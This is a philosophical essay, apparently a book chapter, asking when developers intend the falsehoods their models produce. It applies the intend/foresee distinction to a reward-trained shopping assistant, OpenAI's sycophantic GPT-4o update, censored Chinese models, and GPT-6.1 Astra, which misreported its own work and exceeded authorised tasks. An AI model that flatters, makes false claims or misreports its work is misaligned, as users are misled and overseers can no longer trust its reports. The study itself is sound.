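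"Effective intent" seems to me another term for function. It refers to what the reward selected for, and it explains the false claims without requiring that any designer wanted them. This is a good reason to doubt that designers' intent must lie behind every such claim. It is weak evidence that the model intends anything in a richer sense, since the chick in the nest has effective intent too. It also doesn't rule out that the designers wanted the false claims. Dennett's robot got all its goals from the sleeper in the capsule, but could still end up working against him after another robot persuaded it to. Similarly, a model can get its tendencies from a reward its developer chose, whether she wants exactly what the model does or something quite different, and tests on the model alone can't show which.

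## When does a design goal amount to an intention to misrepresent?

A developer who sets a reward may know that training towards her goal will also produce false answers. She intends those answers if she brings them about in order to reach the goal. They are only a foreseen side effect if she expects them but doesn't pursue them, either for themselves or as a means to something else. Philosophers have studied the difference between intended means and foreseen side effects mostly in cases of killing, but it applies to false statements too.

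### Two bombers

The standard example comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman, and Di Nucci quotes it in *Double Effect and Terror Bombing*. Two pilots want to weaken an enemy country by bombing it. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school, because killing the children will terrify the population. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions plant. He knows that the children in the school next door will die, and after much worry has decided that destroying the plant is worth it. Bratman holds that Terror Bomber intends the deaths as a means, while Strategic Bomber only expects them.

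Defenders of the doctrine of double effect use the pilots to argue that a person may sometimes cause a harm as a side effect when it would be wrong to cause the same harm on purpose. Di Nucci thinks the example doesn't support them, and reports that his tests of people's intuitions found no evidence that they judge the pilots differently. But Strategic Bomber could be just as bad as Terror Bomber and still have a different plan, and whether someone meant to mislead depends on their plan.

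Di Nucci also questions the difference in plans. Suppose both pilots believe that killing the children would weaken the enemy, that destroying the plant would too, and that neither can happen without the other. They now have the same goal and the same beliefs, so it is unclear where a difference in intention could come from. Bratman answers that an intention is a state of mind in its own right, not just a combination of desires and beliefs. A person can settle on one of two equally attractive plans, and doing so will shape what she does next. Similarly, two developers could choose the same reward, knowing equally well what it will produce, and differ in what they intend, though nobody could detect that difference from the reward alone.

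Bratman added that he wasn't denying that Strategic Bomber kills the children *intentionally*. *Two Faces of Intention* (Bratman, 1984) argues that people can do something intentionally without intending to do it. Bratman imagined playing two video games at once, one with each hand, and trying to hit a target in each. He knows the machines are linked so that he can't hit both. He hits one through skill, and so hits it intentionally. If that required intending to hit it, he must also have intended to hit the other, since he was trying equally hard. He would then have had two intentions that he knew couldn't both succeed, which is irrational, yet playing both games was sensible. Bratman concluded that acting intentionally requires intending something, but not necessarily the thing one does.

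This matters because the traditional definition of deception requires *intentionally causing* a false belief. If Bratman is right, a developer might do that without intending anyone to believe anything false.

### Three marks of an intention

In Bratman's theory, an intention, unlike a mere expectation, sets problems for later planning, rules out conflicting plans and guides effort. Someone who intends to fly home on Sunday evening has to work out how to get to the airport. She can't sensibly plan to be at dinner across town when the plane leaves. On the way she keeps an eye on the clock, and if the bus is late she takes a taxi.

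The pilots differ in all of these ways. Terror Bomber has to find out when the school will be full. He can't agree to a troop movement that would prompt the enemy to evacuate the children, and if the children move to another building, he changes his target. Strategic Bomber doesn't need to know when the school is full. He can welcome an evacuation, and if the children leave, he bombs the plant as before.

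Suppose a developer trains a shopping assistant on customer approval, knowing that customers will approve of some false answers. She has to work out how to raise approval. If she also intended to misrepresent the products, we would expect her to work on other problems too, such as which features the assistant can safely claim a product has when it doesn't, or how to phrase a false claim so that customers don't check it. However, even a dishonest developer might not need to work on these, because training selects for answers that please customers.

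Suppose a colleague offers the developer a filter that compares each answer with the product table and blocks any claim that the table contradicts. The filter conflicts with her plan if she intends the false claims, but not if she only expects them. She might also refuse it because it lowers the ratings, so a refusal isn't conclusive. A remedy that had no drawback for her would be a better test. When Liang and colleagues let their simulated customers see how a purchase turned out before rating it, the assistant became more honest and satisfaction still rose. If the developer turned down a change like this even though it was cheap and left her ratings just as high, her refusal would be hard to explain unless she wanted the false claims.

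The last mark of intention is that the developer would see a problem to fix if the next version of the assistant answered honestly, even if it got the same ratings. A developer who merely expected the false claims would be relieved or wouldn't notice.

Reward training complicates this, because the algorithm makes most of the adjustments. If a false "yes" stops pleasing customers, training shifts towards whatever pleases them instead. The algorithm, not the developer, is guiding the model, and it guides it towards approval rather than falsehood. Bratman stresses that plans are usually partial, in that people settle on an end and fill in the means later. Reward training lets a developer leave the means to an algorithm, like a manager who tells a salesman to increase sales and not to tell him how he did it.

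A developer who rewards a model for high ratings without specifying how it should earn them doesn't by that alone intend to mislead anyone. But suppose she reads the transcripts, sees that the model is making false claims, and keeps the reward unchanged because those claims are holding the ratings up. She is then using the false claims as a means to high ratings, even though she didn't choose them when she set the reward. An intention to misrepresent can therefore begin when a developer decides to release a model, long after its training.

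### Would she miss the falsehoods?

A more direct test is to ask what would count as failure. According to *Intention, Foresight and Responsibility*, which analyses intention as a legal concept, an action at least partly fails if its intended effect doesn't occur, but its success doesn't depend on whether a foreseen side effect occurs.

Asking a developer whether she would be satisfied with equal ratings and no falsehood is a poor test of whether she intends to misrepresent. Most developers would sincerely say yes, but so would a swindler if honest answers brought in the same money at less risk. A burglar would rather the owner handed over the jewels, but he still intends to break in. People rarely insist on one means when another would get them the same result, so the test would clear nearly everyone.

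A stricter version keeps the honest developer's actual plan and removes only the false belief. The assistant says that the television has 8K resolution, but the customer looks at the box and doesn't believe it. The swindler's plan fails, because he was counting on the customer to believe the claim. The honest developer also loses a good rating. The false belief therefore helps to cause the approval that she wants, unlike the deaths of the children next to the munitions plant, which do nothing to destroy the plant.

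Even so, a developer can benefit from misrepresentation without using it as her means. Suppose a café owner plays loud music to raise her takings by drawing people in. She knows that the music also makes people eat faster, which raises her takings too. If they lingered, she would earn less, but her plan of drawing people in would still have worked. Likewise, a developer who counts on good advice to earn high ratings may know that some ratings will come from false assurances, without relying on those assurances. But if her sales forecast for the cheap television assumes that customers will believe it has 8K, she is relying on them. The test is useful only to someone who already knows a good deal about how the developer expected to succeed.

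Any test of this kind also faces a well-known objection called the problem of closeness. *The Intend/Foresee Distinction and the Problem of "Closeness"* presents it as the worry that the distinction is too flexible to support serious moral conclusions. If we can separate what Strategic Bomber intends from what he foresees, then with a little cleverness we can do the same for Terror Bomber. Terror Bomber needs the population to believe that the children are dead, but only until the enemy surrenders. His plan would still have worked if the children turned up alive afterwards, so perhaps he intends only that they *seem* dead.

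A crooked salesman can make the same argument. He needs the customer to believe that the television has 8K, but he doesn't need her belief to be false, and he would be delighted if the set did have 8K. He could say that he intended her to believe it and merely foresaw that her belief would be false. If that excused him, it would excuse almost every liar.

One reply is that some effects are too close to what a person intends for him to claim he didn't intend them. Nobody who blows a man to pieces can claim that he only meant to move him out of the way. This seems right, but it provides no measure of closeness. Another reply distinguishes what an action causes from what it consists in. Destroying a plant may cause deaths next door, but a customer's belief that a 4K television has 8K resolution is itself a false belief, not the cause of one. So a salesman who knows that the television is 4K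 can't intend her to believe that it has 8K and treat the falsity of that belief as a separate consequence.

The answer is simpler for deception, because it is enough to cause a belief intentionally while knowing that it is false. Nobody has to intend the falsity. The salesman intends her to have the belief and knows that it's false, so he deceives her, even if he would be pleased to discover that the screen was 8K. The traditional definition could perhaps be read as requiring him to intend the falsity too, but that reading would excuse him, which is a good reason to reject it.

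This answer makes it harder to deny that the developer intends to misrepresent. She presumably intends customers to believe what her assistant tells them, since an assistant is useless if nobody believes it, and she knows that some of what it tells them is false.

### No thought about this sentence

A newspaper editor intends her readers to believe what the paper prints, and she knows from experience that some of it will be wrong, but she doesn't deceive them each time the paper makes a mistake. So a general intention that people believe one's output, even with general knowledge that it contains errors, isn't enough for deception.

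The fact that the editor and the developer have no thought about the particular sentence does not explain this, because a person can intend something for people he has never thought of individually. A man who poisons a village well intends to kill whoever drinks from it, and if a traveller drinks from it and dies, the poisoner has murdered him. A fraudster who emails the same fake invoice to a million addresses deceives everyone who believes it. His intention covers the whole class of messages, and therefore each message in it. He also knows that every invoice is fake.

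The developer's class is "answers that customers approve of", which includes both true and false answers. In the shopping experiment, the table showed the feature as present, unspecified and absent equally often. After training, about 39% of Llama-3-8b's affirmations were correct, 34% were unsupported and 27% contradicted the table. Suppose the developer knows these figures and hears only that her assistant has told somebody "yes". She has no firm basis for believing this answer is false, but no good reason to believe it's true either. That rules out deception on the traditional definition, but not on Carson's.

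But the same figures let her identify a narrower class of answers, those that affirm features the table lists as absent. If the table is accurate, all of those answers are false. If her plan relies on them, she is in the same position as the fraudster, and her intention covers every customer who believes one.

The owners of a casino intend that players lose money over the year, but they don't need any given player to lose any given hand. Similarly, a developer might aim only at an average rating, expecting some false assurances to contribute to it but not caring whether a particular customer hears one. It would be odd to say that she intended that customer's false belief. But a fraudster who needs only a hundred victims out of a million doesn't need any particular one either, and he still deceives each person who pays. The difference seems to be whether the developer's plan relies on customers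 believing the answers despite what the table shows, or just on customers being pleased. If it relies on false assurances to reach her target, she can't defend herself by saying that she didn't need any particular one.

Researchers who train models that misrepresent may predict the false answers, and even arrange the conditions for them, without intending them. Liang and colleagues had seen false claims in their earlier work and designed their scenarios so that honest answers would disappoint, so they presumably expected the trained assistant to make false claims. But if the assistant had stayed honest, the result would have been surprising and would still have answered their question.

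Other experimenters need their models to produce falsehoods. Bottman and Oblomkov wanted to know whether a probe could still read the truth from models that bluffed, so when they rewarded unproved verdicts, they plausibly intended false verdicts as a means of finding out. They deceived nobody, because they told their readers what they had done. The shopping experiment deceived no customers either, because a language model played the customers. Someone can therefore intend a model to produce false statements without intending any person to believe them, and deceiving a person through a model requires both intentions. A commercial developer will usually already intend users to believe her product's statements, because people use it to learn things.

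### Five grades of involvement

Developers can be involved in a trained misrepresentation to very different degrees. Here are five, with the shopping assistant as the example:

- **Aiming at the false statement.** The developer sees that false claims about missing features sell the cheap television, and adjusts the reward to get more of them.
- **Accepting it as a known cost.** She has seen how often the assistant claims missing features and wishes the figure were lower, but she releases it because the ratings are good.
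- **Avoiding finding out.** She suspects a problem. When a colleague offers to compare the transcripts with the product tables, she tells him not to.
- **Negligence.** It never occurs to her to check, although any competent developer would have done so.
- **No ground for expecting it.** She made the checks that anyone could reasonably have asked for, and they found nothing.

Knowingly accepting a bad effect includes knowingly accepting the risk of one. Kneer and Stuart, in *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, follow American criminal law in defining recklessness as knowing that an action carries a substantial risk of harm and doing it anyway. A developer is reckless in this sense if she goes ahead with a design that she thinks is fairly likely, but not certain, to produce false claims.

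On Bratman's account, only the developer who aims at the false statement intends it. The main alternative goes back to Jeremy Bentham, who called some consequences "obliquely" intentional. As Bratman explains it, Bentham's distinction suggests that people bring something about intentionally if they expect it to result from something else they intend. That would include the developer who accepts false answers as a known side effect, at least if she thinks they are likely.

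| The developer | Does she intend the false answers? (Bratman) | Does she bring them about intentionally? (Bentham) |
|---|---|---|
| Aims at them | Yes | Yes |
| Accepts them as a known cost | No | Yes, if she thinks them likely |
| Avoids finding out | No | Only if she expects them anyway |
| Is negligent | No | No |
| Has no ground to expect them | No | No |

Most of the philosophical disagreement is about bad side effects that people foresee. Rozeboom, in *Side Effects and the Structure of Deliberation*, describes this as a puzzle about decisions. When people decide on an option, they seem to decide on all of it, including the bad side effects they have taken into account. They also seem to intend what they have decided on. Together these claims imply that Strategic Bomber intends the children's deaths. Gilbert Harman and Stewart Goetz avoid this conclusion by denying that people decide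 on the whole option, while Bratman denies that people intend everything they decide on. Rozeboom agrees with Bratman but explains the point differently. Roughley, in *The Double Failure of 'Double Effect'*, calls the attitude towards a foreseen bad side effect "acceptance" and treats it as different in kind from intention.

*Contrastive Intentions* offers a different solution, on which people always intend one thing *rather than* another. It can then be wrong to say that someone intends a known side effect but right to say that she intends it rather than some alternative. This fits how laboratories choose between candidate models. If a developer releases a dishonest assistant over an honest one with slightly lower ratings, it sounds odd to say that she intends to misinform customers, but not that she intends to release the assistant that misinforms them rather than the one that doesn't.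 The usual definitions of deception don't mention alternatives, though, so they would have to change before this account could settle whether she deceives anyone.

A developer who avoids finding out whether her model makes false claims intends to stay ignorant, but not necessarily to misrepresent. She works out how to avoid the evidence, and she turns down an audit because it conflicts with her plan. Her behaviour is suspicious, because people rarely avoid information they expect to be harmless. But she might be relying on the false claims, or she might just be afraid of a delay.

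Negligence isn't intention on any of these theories, because a negligent developer doesn't think about the false answers at all. This limits Bergstrom and Ogbunu's charge that chatbot designers care too little for the truth. Such designers could be knowingly accepting false answers, or they could just be negligent, and only knowing acceptance is close to an intention to mislead.

### What people call intentional

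Ordinary speakers seem to be stricter than Bratman about known harms. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two short stories. In one, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will increase profits but harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants as much profit as he can make. The programme goes ahead and harms the environment. The other story is the same except that the programme helps the environment, and the chairman says he doesn't care about helping it. Of those who read about the harm, 82% said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23% of the other group said he helped it intentionally.

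Knobe found the same difference when he asked 42 people about a lieutenant who sends his soldiers to take a hill and doesn't care what happens to them. When the order put soldiers in the line of fire, 77% said he had done this intentionally, compared with 30% when the order took soldiers out of the line of fire. Alfred Mele, a philosopher who had argued that nobody brings about a side effect intentionally, withdrew the claim in response to an early version of Knobe's paper.

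Presumably most people would say the same of a developer who knowingly accepts false answers for the sake of ratings, although Knobe's stories weren't about false statements. But they may just be blaming her rather than describing her intention. The chairman is equally indifferent in both stories, so if "intentionally" referred only to his state of mind, the two groups should have given similar answers. Instead, their answers varied with praise and blame. Across the two experiments, ratings on a scale from 0 to 6 averaged 4.8 for blame and 1.4 for praise, and these ratings correlated with judgments of intentionality at 0.53.

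People may call the harm intentional because the ordinary concept of intentional action is partly moral, or because denying that it was intentional would sound like excusing the chairman. In a reply to his critics Fred Adams and Annie Steadman, Knobe notes that they agree moral considerations affect how people use the word, but question what this shows. The wording may matter too. In 2018 Masaharu Mizumoto reported a similar asymmetry when he gave people no story and asked only how natural the adverb sounded with different verbs.

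Bratman's distinction fits the results well. He wanted to let our interest in responsibility affect which actions we call intentional, without affecting which intentions we think people have. On this view, 82% of people can say the chairman harmed the environment intentionally even if few of them think he was trying to harm it.

*Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) provides some evidence that people do distinguish between these. Each of the 513 participants read a story about Jarvis, who manages potato fields for a farming company and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was an employee, a subcontracting company or a robot, and either knew about the pollution or didn't. People became ill in some versions but not in others, depending on the weather. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how wrong the action was, how much blame Jarvis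 deserved, and how far they agreed that Jarvis knew he would pollute the water and that he wanted to.

People blamed Jarvis much more when he knew. They were also somewhat more willing to say that he *wanted* to pollute the water, but average agreement stayed below the middle of the scale in every condition. Stuart and Kneer didn't ask whether he acted intentionally, and people can intend to do something without wanting to, such as visit the dentist. Still, it seems people can blame someone heavily for a harm he knew about without thinking he sought it.

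So these judgments are better evidence of blame than of intention in Bratman's sense, but they are still relevant to deception. If "intentionally" in the traditional definition has its everyday meaning, a developer who accepts false answers as a known side effect may well satisfy that part of the definition. She doesn't satisfy it if the word means that she must intend the false belief.

The effect also appears when a group is responsible. Michael and Szigeti (2018), in *The Group Knobe Effect*, replaced the chairman with a company's board and asked 65 people how far they agreed that the board had acted intentionally. Of those who read about the harm, 96.8% agreed, compared with about a fifth of those who read about the benefit. In a larger experiment with 411 people, the board had three named members. In some versions all three personally opposed the programme, but a decision protocol gave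 their views no influence. Their opposition reduced the average rating of how intentionally the members had acted from 6.01 to 5.08 on a scale from 0 to 8. The board's rating fell only from 6.00 to 5.61, and the blame or praise it received hardly changed. Michael and Szigeti concluded that people attribute intentions to groups as such, not just to their members.

A 2022 replication supports only part of this. In its board experiment, which had 650 participants, people again rated the harm as more intentional than the benefit, with averages of 5.85 and 4.36. But this time the members' opposition considerably reduced the board's rating, from 5.76 to 4.52. Nearly half of the participants gave the board and its members identical ratings, so it seems that many people judge a board by judging its members.

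Stuart and Kneer's comparison of the employee, the company and the robot is another reason for caution. Participants attributed knowledge to all three to a similar degree. When offered more careful wordings, such as that the robot "had information" about the pollution, they showed no special preference for them in the robot's case. If people say that a farm robot knows things as readily as they say it of a company, these attributions are weak evidence that either has a mind.

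When somebody became ill, people blamed the robot less than they blamed the employee or the company. Oddly, they also blamed it less than a robot whose fertiliser happened to hurt nobody, though this difference was clear only when the robot knew about the pollution. Stuart and Kneer suggest that when there are victims, people look for a human to hold responsible.

A company might still benefit from having a sophisticated machine to blame. Kneer and Stuart had 347 people read about a company that puts a robot in charge of its fields, where the robot knowingly takes a 20% risk of polluting the groundwater. Participants judged the company less reckless when the robot understood pollution, human health and other people's minds than when it had only simple concepts such as potatoes and dollars. Kneer and Stuart interpret this as blame shifting from the company to the machine, but the difference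 in blame for the company narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.055). A simpler explanation is that people may have judged the company more harshly because leaving fertiliser to a robot with no concept of pollution is a worse decision.

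## What did developers aim at in the documented cases?

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, and began withdrawing it three days later. Outsiders know more about the developer's decisions here than in any similar case, because OpenAI published an account of them and journalists later interviewed employees. Outsiders know much less about what the model represented. For the Chinese models that repeat official accounts of political events, they know much more about what the models represented than about the developers' decisions.

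### OpenAI's flattering update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the company scores answers during training on several things at once, including whether they are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter people and agree with them.

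OpenAI's first public statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as something the company already used to teach its models, but the later account calls it an additional signal. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, was surprised that OpenAI had apparently never used the data this way before. Perhaps OpenAI had used it differently. If the company had rewarded thumbs-up for years, it should have had a better idea of the effects.

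In its first statement, OpenAI said it was aiming for a personality that felt more intuitive and effective. Its Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy. But OpenAI also wanted people to keep coming back. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees for the New York Times. They reported that by April 2025 the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT daily or weekly had become an important measure. OpenAI tested several candidate updates on small groups of users. Users preferred the answers from one, known internally as HH, and, according to four employees, were more likely to come back to it every day.

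The sources disagree about what OpenAI knew before the release. By its own account, the automated tests looked good and the users in the trial liked the model. Some expert testers said that it "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing. No release test measured sycophancy, although people at the company had been discussing the risk for a while. The testers' impressions were therefore the only grounds for holding the update back, and OpenAI chose to launch.

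Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a clearer warning before the release. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users with over-the-top language, and three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI's version could be literally true, since it covers only what testers flagged in hands-on testing, but it leaves the impression that nobody had identified the problem. The company's leaders had also received a series of strange emails in March from people who thought ChatGPT was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. Anthropic, a competitor, had had a test for sycophancy since 2022.

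OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. On Sunday night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version. The fast withdrawal is consistent with a company that never wanted flattery, but also with one that cared only about approval, because users were complaining loudly by then.

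OpenAI's choice of replacement is more informative. OpenAI said that the restored version gave more balanced responses. Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify it as the March update, GG, and report that OpenAI didn't go back further because it didn't want to lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding. Yet Sam Altman, the chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. If these accounts are right, OpenAI knowingly restored a somewhat sycophantic model because of its other merits.

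OpenAI also promised to treat deception and hallucination (stating made-up facts) as reasons to block a launch. Before the incident, it had mostly used its tests for these problems to track progress. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it promised to give more weight to long-term user satisfaction. That still rewards satisfaction rather than truth, but it might help anyway, as later ratings did in the shopping experiment.

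Lawsuits against OpenAI make stronger claims about its intentions, although these are only allegations. Allan Brooks, a Toronto recruiter, says in his *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025) that the company designed ChatGPT to be "addictive, deceptive and sycophantic". In the same passage, he calls the harm he suffered the foreseeable consequence of a decision to cut safety testing short. Only the first of these claims accuses OpenAI of aiming to deceive, because a company that cuts testing short may just be negligent. *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that Altman overruled his safety team and squeezed months of testing into a week, but that was before GPT-4o's original launch in 2024, a year before the thumbs reward.

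Other plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of pursuing engagement. TIME reports on a suit by the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after months of talking to ChatGPT. OpenAI's 2022 guidelines required the chatbot to refuse to talk about self-harm, but the company amended them before the 2024 launch to say that it should not "change or quit the conversation". The family's lawyer calls this an intentional decision to put engagement first. *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (Geo News, 2026) reports that eight American states sued in October 2026, alleging that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable in ways that encourage users to trust it. This is closer to an intention to cause belief, but nearly every developer wants users to trust its product. To establish deception, the states would need to show that OpenAI wanted users to trust answers it knew or believed to be false.

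I can find nothing to suggest that anyone at OpenAI adjusted the reward to get flattery, so direct aim is unlikely. Nor did anyone reportedly avoid finding out about the problem, since work on sycophancy tests was already under way. That leaves negligence or the acceptance of a known risk, and which it was depends largely on whether the people who approved HH had read the warnings in the Slack channel. If they had, they accepted the risk for the sake of the ratings. If the warnings reached them only as a feeling that something was off, negligence fits better. The restoration of GG is easier to classify, because by then Altman had described the problem in public.

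These grades are for flattery, and there is little evidence that the flattery was a trained misrepresentation. When a user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". This may have conflicted with what GPT-4o represented about the café's prospects, but neither OpenAI nor the journalists reported any measurement of that. Almost anything has potential, so the reply is closer to misleading with a true statement (paltering) than to making a false one.

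ChatGPT also made plainly false claims, such as that Brooks had invented a mathematical formula that would break the internet. But the model's representation of the formula may have shifted along with its answers over a long, excited conversation, which would make the claim an error. A researcher could check this by showing the same model the formula in a new conversation, as a stranger's work, and asking whether it is any good.

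### Models that give an official line

Chinese developers' models often repeat the government's account of sensitive events. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) put 90 questions on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of the Uyghurs to two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The models often refused to answer or gave false answers, but occasionally they answered correctly. When asked how policies in Xinjiang had affected Uyghur culture, the larger model replied that the government had always protected that culture.

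The researchers then tried to get the truth out of the models without teaching it to them. First, they gave the model an unfinished transcript in which a "Chinese AI" evades the question and an "Unbiased AI" is about to reply. The model continued with much more accurate information, as did three much larger Chinese models, including DeepSeek-R1. They also fine-tuned the Qwen3 models on examples of honesty unrelated to China. Over ten attempts at each question, this raised the share of relevant facts the smaller model produced from 26% to 73%. Since the examples contained none of those facts, the model must already have had them.

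The models could also recognise their own false answers as false. When Casademunt and colleagues showed a model one of its answers as if another model had written it, the model judged it almost as accurately as GPT-4.1 mini, an uncensored model from OpenAI. Linear probes that they had trained on unrelated statements could also distinguish many of the false answers from the true ones.

The researchers kept only the 100 of 960 candidate questions that the larger model answered least accurately, so the rates don't describe its ordinary behaviour. GPT-4.1 mini also supplied the facts that counted as true, though a second model checked them. And when the researchers asked the smaller model whether its last answer had been inaccurate, it said yes more often after truthful answers than after false ones. Even so, these results are much better evidence of a conflict between output and representation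 than anyone has for GPT-4o.

Studies of DeepSeek support the same conclusion. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) audited the model on 646 politically sensitive topics, and only 12 produced an error or an empty reply. More often, the final answer differed from the model's visible reasoning and contained more phrases typical of state newspapers such as the *People's Daily*. *Steering the CensorShip* (2025) reports that after researchers adjusted DeepSeek-R1's activations, the model could list reasons why Tiananmen is a taboo subject.

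None of these researchers had the developers' training records, so they inferred the aim from the outputs. Deliberate training is the most likely explanation, because the errors are concentrated on subjects that the government restricts and the model often has the correct facts. However, a model could also pick up official phrases just by learning to predict Chinese text.

In China, the developer's aim is hard to separate from the state's. The country's 2023 rules require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that undermines state power or national unity. An engineer might dislike these rules and train the model to follow them only because her company couldn't otherwise offer it in China. She would still intend the model to give the official answers, because they are her means of getting it approved and not a side effect. Similarly, a shop assistant who lies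 to customers to keep her job intends to mislead them, though the pressure may excuse her.

Under a 2024 Chinese technical standard, a model should refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden test questions and no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones. The permitted questions have to cover China's political system and history, so a developer can't satisfy the state by blocking the whole subject. Even if the rules never require a particular falsehood, they make a bland official answer safer than refusing to answer or telling the truth.

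It is less clear whether the developer also intends users to *believe* the official answer. The answer may be meant for the regulator, who needs to see the right words but doesn't need to believe them. Many Chinese users recognise an official line. Users abroad, who can download these models freely, may be more easily misled. But no Chinese rule requires the developer to mislead them, and their false beliefs may be only a side effect of releasing the same model everywhere. Some developers may believe what the model says, in which case they aren't deceiving anyone. The grade is therefore direct aim at the statements, with an aim at false beliefs unproven. The state is more likely than the developer to have aimed at false beliefs.

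### What a model says about its own experience

Developers also influence what a model says about itself. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that ChatGPT told users it understood them, and that its 2024 voice mode sighed and paused for breath. ChatGPT doesn't breathe, and probably few listeners thought it did. Experts disagree about whether it has any feelings or experiences.

In its 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI told its models to treat the question of whether they are conscious as open. Joanne Jang, then head of model behaviour there, wrote that June that the models often just answered "no", and that OpenAI was working on it. So OpenAI knowingly accepted, at least for a while, a more confident answer than the one it wanted. Anthropic took a similar position on moral status in the constitution it published for its model Claude in January 2026. It wrote that it could train Claude to deny confidently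 that its interests matter morally, but that the evidence didn't support such confidence.

A developer who trains her model to answer with a confident "no" is sincere if she believes that answer, even if it is wrong. If she thinks the question is open and chose "no" because it causes less trouble, she doesn't believe what her model says, which is all that Carson's definition requires of her state of mind. But both his definition and the traditional one count her as deceiving users only if they end up with a false belief, and nobody can currently show that "no" is false. The same goes for a developer who trains a companion app to say "yes". So we may know which answer a developer aimed at without knowing whether she deceived anyone.

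A trained misrepresentation doesn't depend on the truth in this way, because it only has to conflict with the model's own representation. In 2025 Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt reported that a Llama model claimed to have experiences more often when they suppressed activation patterns associated with deception and role play. The model's usual denials might conflict with something it represents, or the same patterns may just keep it to its normal manner as an assistant. Whatever it represents about its own experience probably comes from human writing about AI, which is a poor guide to whether it has experiences.

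### The model OpenAI held back

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), which relies on a Wall Street Journal report, states that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests, and that in some of them it didn't accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks users had authorised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point. The reports don't specify which tests it failed or how badly.

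They don't say what training rewarded either, but Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* gives a hint. The model had become better at avoiding "laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. Jain said it was hard to keep a model within its limits while getting it to push through obstacles. A reward for finished work could plausibly encourage a model to report work as finished when it isn't, much as a reward for satisfaction encouraged the shopping assistant to say "yes". OpenAI said it would investigate the cause.

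OpenAI had a more capable model, learned that it misreported its own work, and decided not to release it. This was close to the test of offering a developer an honest alternative and seeing whether she refuses it, except that here choosing honesty meant giving up a release. A company that relied on such misreports would have had no reason to do that. However, the model also tended to exceed its authority, which might have been enough to stop the release by itself, and OpenAI was already under scrutiny because its agents had broken into another company's systems that summer. The decision is good evidence that OpenAI didn't aim at the false reports, but weaker evidence of how much it would give up to prevent them.

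*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's safety report on two later models, which it did release. The models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". OpenAI had measured this fault before release, so it knowingly accepted it. It also published the finding, which a developer relying on users' ignorance would be unlikely to do, though few users read such reports.

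### The changes to Grok's instructions

In the cases so far, the company spoke as a whole, as when OpenAI wrote of the GPT-4o update that "we decided to launch the model". xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, instead blamed unapproved changes when its chatbot Grok misbehaved in 2025. In February, users found an instruction in Grok's system prompt to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, said that an employee had added it without asking anyone, and the company removed it. In May, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the prompt, said that it violated company policy, and promised to publish its prompts and review changes more strictly.

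Grok's answers weren't trained misrepresentations, because no reward was involved. An instruction is easier to trace to a person's intention than a reward is, because somebody has to write it. Whoever wrote the February instruction wanted Grok to leave those sources out, but may have sincerely thought the sources unfair, in which case they weren't trying to deceive anyone.

The main evidence that xAI didn't want the same thing is its own word. The February change flattered the company's owner, which is a reason for suspicion but doesn't show that he or any other manager asked for it. xAI removed the line after users found it, but an embarrassed company would have done that whether or not it had approved the change.

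### Grades

| Case | What the developer was after | Grade | How secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 release | User approval and regular use | Negligence or acceptance of a known risk of flattery | Direct aim is unlikely; the choice between the two depends on disputed reports |
| GPT-4o, return to the March version | Keeping gains in maths, science and coding | Acceptance of flattery as a known cost | Fairly secure, if the reporting is right about the version |
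| Chinese models' official line | Permission to operate | Direct aim at the statements; aim at false beliefs unproven | Moderate, since researchers inferred it from outputs |
| OpenAI models' flat denials of experience, 2025 | An answer that left the question open | Acceptance as a known cost | Fairly secure, but whether the denials are false is unknown |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Probably more complete work | No direct aim; OpenAI shelved the model | Fairly secure, though little is public about the tests |
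| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Release of more capable models | Acceptance of omissions as a known cost | Secure, from OpenAI's own report |
| Grok's instructions | Unknown | Direct aim by whoever wrote them; xAI's own part is disputed | Weak, since it rests on xAI's account |

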